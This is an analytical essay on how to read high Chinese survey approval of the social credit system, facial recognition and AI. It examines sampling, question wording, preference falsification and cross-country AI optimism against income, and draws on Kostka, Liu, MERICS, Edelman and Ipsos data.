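# Interpreting High Public Approval of AI, Surveillance and Social Credit in China

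## The systems, the approval figures and four ways to read them

Opinion surveys in China report high public approval of artificial intelligence (AI), facial recognition, and the government programmes known collectively as the social credit system. Almost 80 percent of respondents support social credit, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI). In a survey of four countries, respondents in China accepted facial recognition more readily than those in Germany, Britain or the United States. In another international survey, 87 percent of Chinese respondents said they trust AI.

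Critics abroad see much of this technology as an instrument of surveillance and repression, so the high approval figures look odd from outside China. A popular explanation is that Chinese people care less about privacy. The Berlin research institute MERICS, in *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), noted that Western discussions often assume this, and that getting an objective view of what people in China think is much harder. It is hard partly because the systems they approve of are difficult to define, especially social credit.

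### What social credit is

The social credit system consists of government blacklists and redlists, and local pilot schemes. Blacklists publicly name people or firms that officials penalise for breaches, and redlists name those they reward for good conduct. Many surveys also count commercial scores, which are ratings that companies run, as part of the system. No authority computes a single national score for each citizen. *China's social credit score*, by the MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee, calls that score "more bogeyman than reality", but the belief that it exists keeps coming up in European parliamentary debates and online commentary.

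Chinese authorities began experimenting with social credit about twenty-five years ago, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, an essay written after June 2024. They wanted to curb counterfeit goods, chains of unpaid debt between companies and a general disregard for regulations. Officials changed the name from "national credit system" to "social credit system" in 2002 to stress that society, not the government, was to build it, so the name misleads people who think it means a rating of their social lives.

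The State Council, China's cabinet, gave social credit its big push with the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). Much of the plan concerns food safety, tax, pricing, public tenders and the honesty of officials. But it also called for credit records on every individual in the country, with special attention to professions from lawyers and teachers to tour guides and vets. It called for credit ranks for people's behaviour online, and for blacklists of those who commit fraud or spread rumours there. Departments and regions were to share their records so that "those breaking trust meet with difficulty at every step". The text therefore gave some basis for the alarm abroad, though not for the idea of a single score.

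The system officials went on to build was patchier. The blacklists are its harshest part. The China Story reports that at least ten million citizens are on a blacklist, about nine million of them on the Supreme People's Court's list of people who refuse to obey a court order. Depending on the list, a person may lose access to planes and high-speed trains, or to loans, subsidies and professional qualifications. Some penalties have been disproportionate. The court blacklisted some companies over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan, and their executives could then neither fly nor leave the country.

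Local pilots got most of the foreign attention. By 2018, 43 municipal governments had one, according to SCCEI's brief. A second SCCEI brief, *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, reports that 19 of about 330 cities run systems combining rewards with punishments. The figures probably differ partly because people use the word "pilot" loosely. Some localities scored residents on whether they quarrelled with neighbours or set off fireworks at forbidden times. Volunteers did the scoring without AI. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the chief economic planning body, ordered that local points could bring rewards but no penalties. At the end of 2020 the central government restricted blacklisting to severe violations and threatened to abolish pilots that did not comply. Rongcheng, the county in Shandong Province with the best-known scheme, made participation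 voluntary. German journalists who went there in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

Commercial scores are a separate kind of system. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the shopping platform Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015. It computed a three-digit score from users' shopping habits and other data, including their friends' scores, which counted for 5 percent. The central bank refused it a credit licence in 2017. Sesame Credit still exists, and using it is voluntary. Such scores have brought people perks such as car sharing without a deposit or faster hotel check-in, so a respondent who thinks of them when a pollster mentions social credit is thinking of something pleasant.

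### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The China Story described a project that might be dying. Beijing has since issued much new regulation for it, mostly about companies. The party leadership and the State Council jointly published the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025) at the end of March 2025. The guidelines still let local governments evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving rewards and without using private information. Any measure that takes away rights must have a basis in law or regulation. The guidelines also add blacklists for the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts, and people on the lists for serious breaches face limits on joining the civil service. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) observed that none of this amounts to a universal score for every person.

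On 20 November 2025 the NDRC issued rules on "credit repair", the procedure for clearing a bad record, which took effect on 1 April 2026. According to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide for companies by the law firm CMS, serious breaches stay public for one to three years, general ones for three months to a year, and minor ones for three months at most, though some are never published. Once the minimum period is over, a company that has put the matter right can sign a pledge and apply through the government website Credit China, which normally has ten working days to answer. The market regulator has parallel rules, in force since 25 December 2025, which treat fines of less than 50,000 yuan on businesses as minor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026). Sources differ on how much a repair erases. CMS writes of removing the negative record, whereas the state newspaper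 Economic Daily, in *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), insisted in October 2026 that repair never deletes the historical fact and only changes its status from "unrepaired" to "repaired".

The corporate framework followed on 29 March 2026, when the State Council's General Office issued the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported it on 2 April. Government departments are to grade firms from A to D at least once a year and publish the results. A firm graded D overall cannot get an A within its own industry. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to remove ratings of firms that local governments set up without authority. China is now building a national grading system close to the one foreigners have imagined, but for companies rather than individuals.

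Ordinary people can easily confuse these systems. In August 2026 the credit specialist Liu Xinhai, in Caixin's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？*, criticized a well-known professor's short video on credit repair. The professor had conflated public credit records, personal bank credit reports, court defaults and the reputation ratings of internet platforms, and viewers could wrongly conclude that Credit China repairs them all. The People's Bank of China, for example, ran a separate one-off amnesty for overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan, which applied only to the central bank's credit reporting system. Liu worried that confused people would go to the wrong office or fall for agents who sell "credit laundering". He did not measure how common the confusion is, but officials have shared it. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the social credit system was, they said they could not figure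 it out and hoped the scholars would tell them.

### Who answers, and what the question names

That confusion matters for surveys because the approval figures come from direct questions, which ask respondents to state their own view openly. A direct question measures approval of whatever the respondent takes the words to mean. One person may take "social credit" to mean the court's defaulter list, and another may think of a waived hotel deposit. Facial recognition can mean unlocking a phone or a police camera at a station. "Trust in AI" is vaguer than either, since someone can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company or ministry behind it. Small design choices, such as whether to offer a neutral option, also shift the result. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this problem, in which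 1,600 respondents in China read about the system in either Western or Chinese terms, and about the monitoring of either financial or social behaviour.

The 80 percent approval figure for social credit comes from samples of internet users, which leave out everyone who is offline and everyone who is online but never fills in questionnaires. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three quarters of adults are online and 80 percent of them approve. Approval among all adults could then be anywhere from 60 percent, if nobody offline approves, to 85 percent, if everybody offline does. Such samples therefore cannot show that 80 percent of "citizens" approve, as SCCEI's brief says. Surveying more people online would not fix this. A random sample of 2,000 already estimates a figure like 80 percent to within about two points, but that margin covers only chance variation in who was selected from the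 people the survey could have reached.

### Four readings and what they predict

Suppose the sample is good and the question clear. There are still four ways to understand a "yes".

The simplest reading is sincere preference. People know roughly what the system does, like it, and say so when surveyed. Another reading is preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because the true one could bring punishment or disapproval. Many outside readers suspect this first when a survey is done in a one-party state, and a promise of confidentiality on a web form may not do much to calm a nervous respondent.

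In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) attribute high approval to limited information. On their account, people answer honestly but do not know how repressive digital surveillance can be. The repression is targeted and mostly invisible to those it spares, and censorship and propaganda hide the rest.

In the last reading, respondents start from different conceptions of order and trust. They may know about the monitoring and still see it as an answer to fraud and broken promises, where a foreign reader sees an intrusion. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, leaned toward this reading, concluding that well-off, educated city dwellers associate social credit more with benefits and honest dealing than with privacy. Researchers writing for the political science site Good Authority link support to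 low trust between people in Chinese society, which makes a score useful as information about strangers. Respondents are honest in both this reading and the sincere preference reading, but here they are approving of something other than what the foreign reader has in mind.

The readings come apart when conditions change. The table gives each in its pure form.

| Reading | If answers become anonymous | If people learn of repressive uses | If the system begins to hurt them |
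|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere preference | Approval holds | Approval holds, because people had already weighed such uses | Approval mostly holds; people accept a cost they knew about |
| Preference falsification | Approval falls | Open answers hold or even rise; private views may sour | Open answers hold; discontent shows in conduct or in anonymous answers |
| Limited information | Approval holds | Approval falls | Approval falls, since being hurt is a way of finding out |
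| Different conceptions of order and trust | Approval holds | Approval falls only if the uses look like abuse by the respondent's own lights | Approval falls if the harm looks arbitrary and holds if it looks deserved |

Each of these tests has limits. Anonymity helps detect falsification but can't distinguish among the other readings. Researchers approximate it with designs such as the list experiment, in which people report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can identify an individual's view of the sensitive one. Telling people about repression might lower approval because they learned something, or because they took the mention of it as a hint about what the researcher wants to hear. Surveys also include very few people who have suffered harm. Ten million blacklisted citizens are less than 1% of the population, so a representative sample of 2,000 would include about fourteen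 of them. High approval in such a sample mostly reflects the views of people who have not been blacklisted.

More than one reading can be true at once. The same person can sincerely like a commercial score, not know how police use data, and be careful about what she writes on a form about the courts. The mixture may well differ between social credit, facial recognition and AI, so a finding about one does not carry over to the others. Two of the readings can also reinforce each other. *Protecting society from itself* (Steinhardt and Göbel, 2026) studied Chinese social media discussion of social credit and found that the state had some success in presenting deeper surveillance as protection against an allegedly normless society. A citizen persuaded by that message does hold a distinct idea of order, but partly because of propaganda. It is hard to see how a survey could measure how much of her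 approval each reading explains.

The choice of reading matters to developers who use opinion data to set an AI system's value target, the set of values or preferences it is built to follow. They have to decide how an assistant should respond when a user asks whether a city should put cameras on every corner, and their private opinions are a weak basis for a product used on every continent. Public opinion looks more legitimate, and surveys are the obvious source. A developer might fit the assistant to majority opinion in each country, which is one form of localization (adapting answers to a country's language, law or opinion), or might average opinion across the world, in which case China's population gives its answers a lot of weight. Either way, 80 percent approval could be recorded as a plain preference for social credit. If the approval is sincere and informed, that is about right. If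 people were hiding dissent, the assistant would present their caution to them as conviction, and if they lacked information, it would help keep them uninformed. If they were approving of honest shopkeepers and enforced court judgments, recording a preference for blacklists would misrepresent their views.

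## Direct surveys of social credit

The best-known source of the 80 percent figure is an online survey that the political scientist Genia Kostka of Freie Universität Berlin ran between February and April 2018. She surveyed 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, her summary of the results published by MERICS, reports that 80 percent somewhat or strongly approved of social credit systems, 19 percent neither approved nor disapproved, and 1 percent, or about 22 people, disapproved. Half of all respondents approved strongly.

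Kostka found respondents by river sampling, in which apps and websites show a survey to whoever is using them and offer a small reward, such as a voucher, for completing it. The offer went to more than 350,000 people, according to the Freie Universität Berlin press release *Study* (2018), so fewer than one in 150 ended up in the sample. The sample matches China's internet users in age, gender and region, but Kostka (2023) concedes in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* that people who take online surveys may be fonder of technology than others, and that the reward may make them view it more favorably. Users did not learn the topic before opting in, though, so opponents of social credit had no reason to skip this survey in particular.

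Approval was 82 percent in cities and 68 percent in the countryside. The overall figure of 80 percent implies that about six in seven respondents lived in cities. If only six in ten had, the same urban and rural approval rates would have given an overall figure of about 76 percent, so the sample's urban tilt makes only a small difference.

### What respondents had in mind

More than 80 percent of respondents used a commercial score, most often Sesame Credit. Only 7 percent knew they were in a pilot run by a local government. Although 43 percent lived in one of the 42 localities with a pilot, only 11 percent of these residents knew they were part of it.

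These numbers are slightly inconsistent. Eleven percent of 43 percent is just under 5 percent of the sample. That leaves about 2 percent, or some fifty people, who believed they were in a government pilot but lived somewhere without one. A few may have moved, or lived in a place whose scheme the researchers missed. Others probably mistook some other rating for a government pilot.

If 80 percent of respondents approve of social credit and at least 80 percent use a commercial score, then at least 60 percent do both, which is three quarters of all approvers. Respondents who knew they were in a government pilot make up at most 7 of those 80 percentage points, or fewer than one approver in eleven. The survey therefore can't measure how people feel about being scored by their government, because hardly any respondents knew they were.

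Respondents may have had more than Sesame Credit in mind. Kostka also asked who should run a nationwide system. Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019) reports that 59 percent chose the central government, 9 percent chose local governments, and 17 percent wanted government to work with private enterprises. Fewer than 2 percent wanted companies to run it alone, and only 1 percent said there should be no nationwide system. So people who had experienced only a company's score mostly wanted the state to take over. Kostka attributes this to "hierarchical trust", meaning that Chinese citizens tend to trust the central government much more than local authorities.

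Those respondents had to imagine the system they were asked about, since in 2018 the government was still promising a nationwide scheme by 2020. The general idea was popular, and a majority trusted Beijing with it, but we can't infer from this how people felt about particular penalties.

Respondents also knew little about the commercial scores, and quite a few users did not know their own Sesame score. Respondents who assumed that companies calculate scores fairly and transparently were more likely to approve, but nobody could check this assumption because the companies had not published their algorithms. In *Social Media in the Scoring Society*, a Cardiff University doctoral thesis based on 417 online questionnaires and 47 interviews, Ma (2021) also found a significant lack of knowledge about the system, and attitudes that mixed support with scepticism and unease.

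Even so, the scores had begun to affect what people did. In Kostka's survey, 72 percent said that a company's social credit assessment influenced what they bought, and 18 percent had changed what they posted on social networks and removed contacts who might lower their own rating. Since only 1 percent of respondents disapproved of social credit, nearly all of those who censored themselves for the sake of a score still said they were neutral or in favour.

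### Which behaviours and penalties people accept

Between January and April 2020, the sociologist Chuncheng Liu and colleagues at the University of California San Diego asked 1,173 urban adults about the penalties directly in an online survey. Liu explains in *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* that, for each question on monitoring, respondents read that some localities had already included a certain behaviour in their systems, then said how far they supported this. Liu also took the penalties from existing or proposed government schemes, so respondents are very unlikely to have thought he meant hotel deposits. The table shows the share who somewhat or strongly supported each item, as reported in SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a brief on Liu's results.

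| Behaviour to monitor | Support | Penalty for a poor record | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on trains | 75% | Exclusion from civil service posts | 78% |
| Spreading rumours online | 74% | Travel restrictions | 77% |
| Domestic violence | 71% | Limits on promotion at work | 68% |
| Misbehaviour on the subway | 68% | Personal details on public credit platforms | 59% |
| Sorting of household rubbish | 59% | Limits on internet use | 48% |
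| Protesting or petitioning the government | 49% | Personal details shown to the neighbourhood | 47% |
| | | Limits on a child's entry to private school | 42% |

Support for the seven penalties averages 60 percent in Liu's survey, which sampled only city dwellers. Kostka's survey asked a more general question and found 82 percent support among city dwellers. The surveys also differ in year and recruitment, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of naming penalties. But lower support for named penalties is what one would expect if people forget about penalties when asked a general question.

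Respondents supported barring people with bad records from the civil service and from travel, but were more reluctant to support penalties that affected the offender's family or exposed him to his neighbours. Liu suspects that the school penalty recalls *lianzuo*, the historical practice of punishing people collectively for one person's offence. Switching jobs, which an official in Zhejiang Province had proposed recording, was the only behaviour Liu asked about that scored below neutral on average (2.75, where 3 is neutral).

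The political items are harder to interpret. Nearly half of respondents supported letting the system record protests and petitions, but the rest did not express support, even though a cautious person could easily have ticked "support". Respondents evidently didn't agree to everything in a government scheme. The figure for online rumours is less certain. Liu's own account gives only "over 40%" in favour, which may count just the strong supporters. "Rumour" can also cover different things. Some respondents will have thought of scams or false cures, especially in the first months of the pandemic, while officials can apply the word to criticism they dislike.

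Supporters' most common reasons were that unruly people need discipline and that the legal system has loopholes. Opponents most often complained about unclear rules and restrictions on personal freedom.

Members of the Chinese Communist Party supported both monitoring and punishment less than other citizens did, and so did people with relatives employed by the government or political institutions. Liu's explanation is that Party members have more to lose from social credit. Many local systems impose extra discipline on people who work for the state, and in Rongcheng the Party committee added a separate metric for its own members, with requirements such as regular volunteering. Ordinary members face this scrutiny but lack the rank to escape it. The explanation is plausible, but Liu arrived at it after seeing the result, and he did not ask members whether they expected to suffer under the system.

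Party members approved less than non-members, which is weak evidence against preference falsification, or hidden dissent. If fear of consequences were the main reason for high approval, one might expect it to raise approval most among people whose careers depend on the Party. The evidence is only weak because members may feel safer speaking their minds than outsiders do.

### Four schemes put to students

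In a study for MERICS, Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Mareike Ohlberg went further by describing real pilot projects to respondents before asking for their opinions. They surveyed 215 students at three mainland universities between December 2018 and April 2019, along with 227 students in Germany and 61 in Taiwan. The students do not represent the general population, but their answers show what these young, educated city people thought of particular measures once they knew what the measures involved.

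The least popular of the four measures targeted people who ignore a court order to pay a debt. Anyone who phones them first hears a recording that says they are blacklisted and asks the caller to persuade them to comply. This measure had 41 percent approval, compared with 57 percent for the most popular one, and 31 percent rated it negatively. As in Liu's survey, a penalty that involves friends and acquaintances did poorly, even though the offender had defied a court.

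The students liked automatic traffic fines best. AI cameras detect a violation, facial recognition identifies the offender, and the fine is issued at once. A third measure extended this to all kinds of behaviour, from paying bills promptly to sorting rubbish, and combined everything into one score that determines, for example, whether a person may book a high-speed train. This is very close to the single citizen score that people abroad imagine. Fifty-three percent of the students approved of it and 23 percent were against it. The last measure used a behaviour-based score to decide who is eligible for a loan, and approval was in the same range.

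Opposition of 23 or 31 percent is far higher than Kostka's 1 percent. Age may explain part of the difference, since older people in her survey approved more. The descriptions probably explain another part, because it is easier to object to a recorded message on a friend's phone than to "social credit". A sample this small and unusual can't show how much each contributes.

In Germany no measure got more than 19 percent. When the researchers converted the average ratings into school grades, the Chinese students' ratings came to a C+, the Taiwanese students' to a C– and the German students' to a D. Taiwan is culturally close to the mainland but has a free press, so the researchers took its middle position as a sign that culture explains only some of the difference. Students on the mainland were also less willing to rely on a stranger's generosity in a hypothetical money game, and more of them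 felt unsafe alone at night. Both would add to the appeal of a system that promises honesty and order.

When asked about risks, the mainland students worried most about government surveillance and about institutions putting their own interests first, and much less about private companies holding their data. Official media in China had mainly warned about the companies. So the students had not simply adopted the official view of privacy, and they were willing to express their concerns about the government, at least in an anonymous web survey.

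Finally, the researchers listed possible benefits and dangers of social credit and asked about the single score again. Approval fell from 53 to 29 percent among the mainland students, did not change in Taiwan and rose slightly in Germany. The 24-point drop is far too large for chance in a group of 215. The researchers attribute it to censorship having hidden the dangers from the students, but their evidence for this cause is weaker. No comparison group answered twice without reading the arguments, so some students may have changed their minds merely because they thought about the question again. The other two countries are weak comparisons, because the German ratings had little room to fall and the Taiwanese group had only 61 people. Among the mainland students, 30 percent had never come across these measures in the media, against 15 percent of the Germans. But 29 percent of the Taiwanese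 hadn't either, despite their free press, so censorship may not be why the mainland students knew little about the subject.

### Why the better-off approve most

Kostka and Liu both found more support among city residents and people with higher incomes or more education. This surprised Kostka, since one might expect these groups to know the most about the threat to privacy. She suggests that they support the system more because they benefit most from it. About 40 percent of the city residents in her survey said that a high commercial score let them skip deposits on shared bicycles, cars and similar services. City residents also more often received priority check-in and better banking conditions.

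If benefits drive approval, people with poor scores should approve less. Kostka's survey found no significant effect of a low score. *China's Social Credit System* (Roelofs 2022), a master's thesis that followed up her work, found a related effect. The better respondents thought they scored compared with friends and family, the more they approved. His 352 Chinese respondents were much younger and better educated than the population, and he did not weight their answers to correct for this, so I would not reject her finding because of his.

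Liu's data fit the benefits explanation less well. People who had used commercial scores were less supportive of both state monitoring and state punishment than people who had not. Perks may well make people like a company's score, but in Liu's sample they did not make people more favourable towards government blacklists.

SCCEI's brief offers a competing explanation, that better-off people support surveillance because they expect it to target others. Authorities often enforce rules meant for everyone most heavily against poor and marginalized people. A lawyer in Shanghai has little reason to fear a penalty for misbehaving on the subway. The same reasoning explains why Party members, who expect extra scrutiny, are less supportive. This explanation fits the pattern better than one based on benefits, though neither survey measured how likely people thought they were to be punished.

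Kostka also thinks that better-off respondents see social credit as a way to fill gaps in regulation, for example by showing whether a restaurant is clean or an online seller is honest. In her whole sample, 76 percent called the lack of trust in Chinese society a problem. Her 2023 article on the same survey supports the general point. The strongest predictor of opposing social credit was the belief that it does not help to make companies obey regulations, with an odds ratio of 9.06. If 1 percent of those who think the system works on companies opposed it, for example, about 8 percent of those who think it doesn't would oppose it. The odds ratio must be a rough estimate, because only 2 percent of the sample, or some 44 people, opposed social credit. The finding also explains why people in general approve, but not why the rich would care more than the poor about honest companies.

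In the 2023 analysis, higher education and income are associated with being neutral or opposed, which seems to contradict the 2019 finding from the same survey. The two analyses may have coded the variables in opposite directions or controlled for different things, and Kostka does not reconcile them. Liu independently found the link between status and approval, so it has better support than any single explanation of it, but it is less certain than the 2019 article alone would suggest.

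### The neutral fifth

About 420 of Kostka's respondents neither approved nor disapproved. She counts them as digital doubters under the broader of her two definitions, because people in China who have doubts are likely to choose the neutral option over open criticism. Doubters make up 21 percent of the sample under this definition and 2 percent under the narrower one, which includes only open opponents.

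Some evidence supports her view. The less confidence respondents had in the government, the more likely they were to be neutral or opposed, and nine tenths of those who were neutral or opposed were neutral. If the neutral respondents were simply indifferent, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern. But people who have lost confidence in the government may also have stopped paying attention to its projects, and so chosen the neutral answer out of lack of interest.

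Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the high approval than it seems. Most respondents knew of no government scheme that applied to them, and most of them approved anyway, so knowing little evidently didn't stop people from having an opinion. Ignorance may explain more in the countryside, where approval was lower. Because so few people disapproved, the difference must consist largely of neutral answers. Rural residents had also received fewer benefits that might lead them to approve, so indifference explains their neutral answers about as well as caution does.

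The survey doesn't show how many neutral respondents had each of these motives. But even if all of them were secret opponents, supporters would outnumber opponents by four to one. Most respondents could be opponents only if many of those who said they approved were also hiding their views. Kostka thinks this is unlikely, partly because interviewees gave similar answers. However, an interviewee has at least as much reason to be careful as someone filling in a web form.

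### A figure from 2018

The 80 percent figure comes from answers collected in 2018, more than eight years ago, and Kostka's 2023 article uses the same answers. Like Kostka, Roelofs found that open opposition was rare in China. Only 3.4 percent of his Chinese respondents disapproved, compared with about 24 percent of 347 Dutch respondents, but his sample is too skewed to update her estimate. Xu and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 that compares the effects of different descriptions of the system, but they did not ask a comparable sample Kostka's question.

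Opinion could have moved either way since. Beijing has restricted what local schemes may do to individuals, which removes some grounds for objection. But the pandemic gave nearly everyone in China direct experience of a government health code that could keep them at home. The title of a later study of participation, *Accepting but not engaging with it*, suggests that people may also approve of local schemes but ignore them. Kostka's 2018 summary called the systems highly popular "for now", and she expected approval to fall once people encountered scores they could not understand or thought unfair.

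## Optimism about AI across countries and its link to economic development

Hardly any other country has a system like social credit, so it is hard to check whether people elsewhere would approve of one in similar numbers. Attitudes to AI are easier to compare because polling companies ask the same questions in dozens of countries. When these polls include China, it ranks at or near the top for optimism. The results show how unusual China is and whether equally optimistic countries also have heavy censorship.

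### The surveys and their questions

The figure of 87 percent for trust in AI comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman. Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted any rating above the midpoint (the top four points) as trust. The table gives percentages from this poll.

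| | China | Brazil | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87 | 67 | 39 | 36 | 32 |
| Embrace its growing use | 54 | 35 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Reject its growing use | 10 | 24 | 42 | 46 | 49 |
| Comfortable with government's use of AI | 77 | 33 | 21 | 22 | 17 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least weekly | 60 | 61 | 38 | 37 | 37 |

China ranks first in both trust in AI and enthusiasm for it, but trust is 33 points higher. More than a third of Chinese respondents neither embrace nor reject the growing use of AI, and most of them must have said they trust it.

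The Chinese trust figure also varies widely. It was nine points lower in November 2023, at 78 percent, and Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), based on the firm's annual survey, put it at 72 percent. A 15-point swing is far larger than the margin of error of about three points either way. Chinese opinion may really have jumped during 2025, when Chinese models such as DeepSeek became famous. But Edelman measured the change from 2023 and left out the 72 percent figure, so the 72 and 87 percent readings may not be strictly comparable. The American figure was 32 percent in both.

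The market research company Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 adults under 75 online in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and asked whether they agreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". China is not among the 30, but it does appear in the Ipsos charts in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). According to a footnote in that report, Ipsos provided the Chinese data for 2025, which may not appear in Ipsos's published reports.

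Readers therefore can't find in Ipsos's report how many Chinese people answered or how the company recruited them. For the same survey, Stanford HAI reports that 59 percent of people globally see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while Ipsos reports 56 percent. Adding China can't account for this gap, because one more country could raise a 30-country average by at most about a point and a half. Differences of two or three points between editions or publishers are best ignored.

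The largest of the three surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. It comes from the University of Melbourne, with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It uses a more practical idea of trust than Edelman's, asking whether people rely on what AI tools produce and feel comfortable sharing the information the tools need. By this measure, 57 percent of people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Acceptance of AI is also higher in emerging economies, at 84 percent compared with 65 percent.

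Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, again found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos thinks attitudes have shifted little since the jump that followed the launch of ChatGPT, so the country figures from 2025 are probably still a fair guide. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, found attitudes toward AI worsening in the United States and Britain, while people in Asian and emerging markets remained far more optimistic.

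Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found less enthusiasm, with more people concerned than excited about AI. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and many people report both. A question that makes people weigh the two feelings against each other will produce a less positive result.

### Income and excitement

The usual explanation for the pattern is that people in poorer countries expect more from new technology. As a rough test, the next table compares Ipsos's figures for the share of people who are excited about AI with approximate World Bank figures for GDP per head in 2024, at market exchange rates.

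The "expected" column comes from a line fitted to all 30 countries in Ipsos's report, without China. It uses the logarithm of GDP per head, so that a doubling of income counts the same for a poor country as for a rich one. The equation is excited share = 85.2 − 10.2 × ln(GDP per head in thousands of dollars). Each doubling of income is associated with an excited share about seven percentage points lower.

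Stanford HAI reports that excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia, and that nervousness was below 50 percent in both. It gives no exact excitement figure for China, but Thailand's was 79 percent, so China's must have been about 79 percent or higher.

| Country | GDP per head ($ thousand) | Excited (%) | Expected from income (%) | Difference | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
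| India | 3 | 65 | 75 | −10 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 80 | 69 | +11 | +37 |
| South Africa | 6 | 61 | 66 | −5 | +14 |
| Thailand | 7 | 79 | 65 | +14 | +21 |
| Brazil | 10 | 57 | 61 | −4 | +11 |
| Malaysia | 12 | 77 | 60 | +17 | +22 |
| China | 13 | 79 or more | 59 | +20 or more | over +29 |
| Argentina | 14 | 43 | 58 | −15 | −3 |
| Mexico | 14 | 65 | 58 | +7 | +11 |
| Japan | 32 | 46 | 50 | −4 | +17 |
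| South Korea | 36 | 69 | 49 | +20 | +29 |
| Britain | 53 | 37 | 45 | −8 | −24 |
| Canada | 54 | 31 | 45 | −14 | −33 |
| Germany | 56 | 45 | 44 | +1 | −1 |
| United States | 86 | 38 | 40 | −2 | −26 |
| Singapore | 91 | 67 | 39 | +28 | +9 |

Across the 30 countries, the correlation between income and excitement about AI is about −0.70, so income accounts for roughly half of the variation between them. That is a lot for a single variable, but predictions based on income are typically off by about ten points. Income alone predicts that about 59 percent of Chinese respondents would be excited about AI, which is at least 20 points too low. Since 59 percent is well above the American or British figure, development can explain a good part of the gap between China and the West, but not all of it.

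Excitement about AI also exceeds what income predicts in several other Asian countries, by about 20 points in South Korea, 28 in Singapore, and a wide margin in Malaysia and Thailand. Japan is the exception. Whatever causes this extra excitement seems to be present in much of East and Southeast Asia, under very different governments.

The relation is also weaker among rich countries. Switzerland and Ireland both have a GDP per head above $100,000, yet a larger share of people there are excited about AI (44 and 41 percent) than in Canada or Belgium (31 and 32 percent), which are about half as rich. So the correlation comes mainly from the gap between a group of mostly poorer, excited countries and a group of mostly richer, doubtful ones. Other differences between these groups, such as their age structure or their newspapers, could produce the same correlation, though Ipsos checked each country's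 median age and concluded that it was not the main cause.

The correlation between countries also doesn't prove that people grow sceptical of AI as they grow richer. Within countries, richer people are mostly less sceptical. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among people with higher incomes and university degrees. In Edelman's poll, 71 percent of the poorest quarter of British respondents thought that generative AI would leave people like them behind, compared with 38 percent of the richest quarter.

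### Who the online panels reach

All three surveys took place online. Nearly everyone in Canada is online, so a Canadian panel can include pensioners and people who left school early. In poorer countries, people who fill in online questionnaires tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne survey's respondents in Nigeria, for example, were disproportionately urban and highly educated. These groups trust AI most, so part of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from comparing whole populations with urban middle classes.

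Figures on AI use suggest that the problem is serious. In the Melbourne survey, 80 percent of respondents in emerging economies use AI regularly, compared with 58 percent in advanced ones. But in Stanford HAI's data on whole populations, use rises strongly with GDP per head.

The two findings are compatible if the surveys reach only part of the population in poorer countries. Suppose a survey panel in a poor country can reach 40 percent of adults, 80 percent of these use AI, and nobody else does. Then 32 percent of all adults use AI. If a panel in a rich country can reach 95 percent of adults and 58 percent of them use AI, at least 55 percent of all adults there do. The poor country then ranks higher in the surveys but lower among all adults, even though both surveys are accurate about the people they reach.

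We can't correct the trust figures in the same way, because people who never go online may still have opinions about AI. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This helps, but comparing graduates with graduates doesn't show how a farmer without a smartphone would have answered.

In China, age at least seems to matter little. Edelman found that 88 percent of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 34 trust AI, as do 86 percent of those over 55, so an excess of young people in the sample would barely change the result. In Britain, 59 percent of the younger group and 18 percent of the older group trust AI. Even if Edelman had surveyed only Germans under 35, trust in Germany would have been 53 percent instead of 39, still 34 points below China. However, the older Chinese people on an online panel may be unusual for their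 age.

### Habits of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it is more common in some countries than in others. The Chinese answers show signs of it.

Edelman asked respondents whether they felt that generative AI was being forced upon them whether they wanted it or not. Among Chinese respondents who trust AI, 85 percent agreed, so nearly three quarters of the entire Chinese sample say both that they trust AI and that it is being forced on them. In the other four countries, between 44 and 49 percent of those who trust AI agreed. In Germany, Britain and the United States, people who distrust AI agreed much more often than those who trust it. Agreement was a complaint in those three countries, but apparently not in China.

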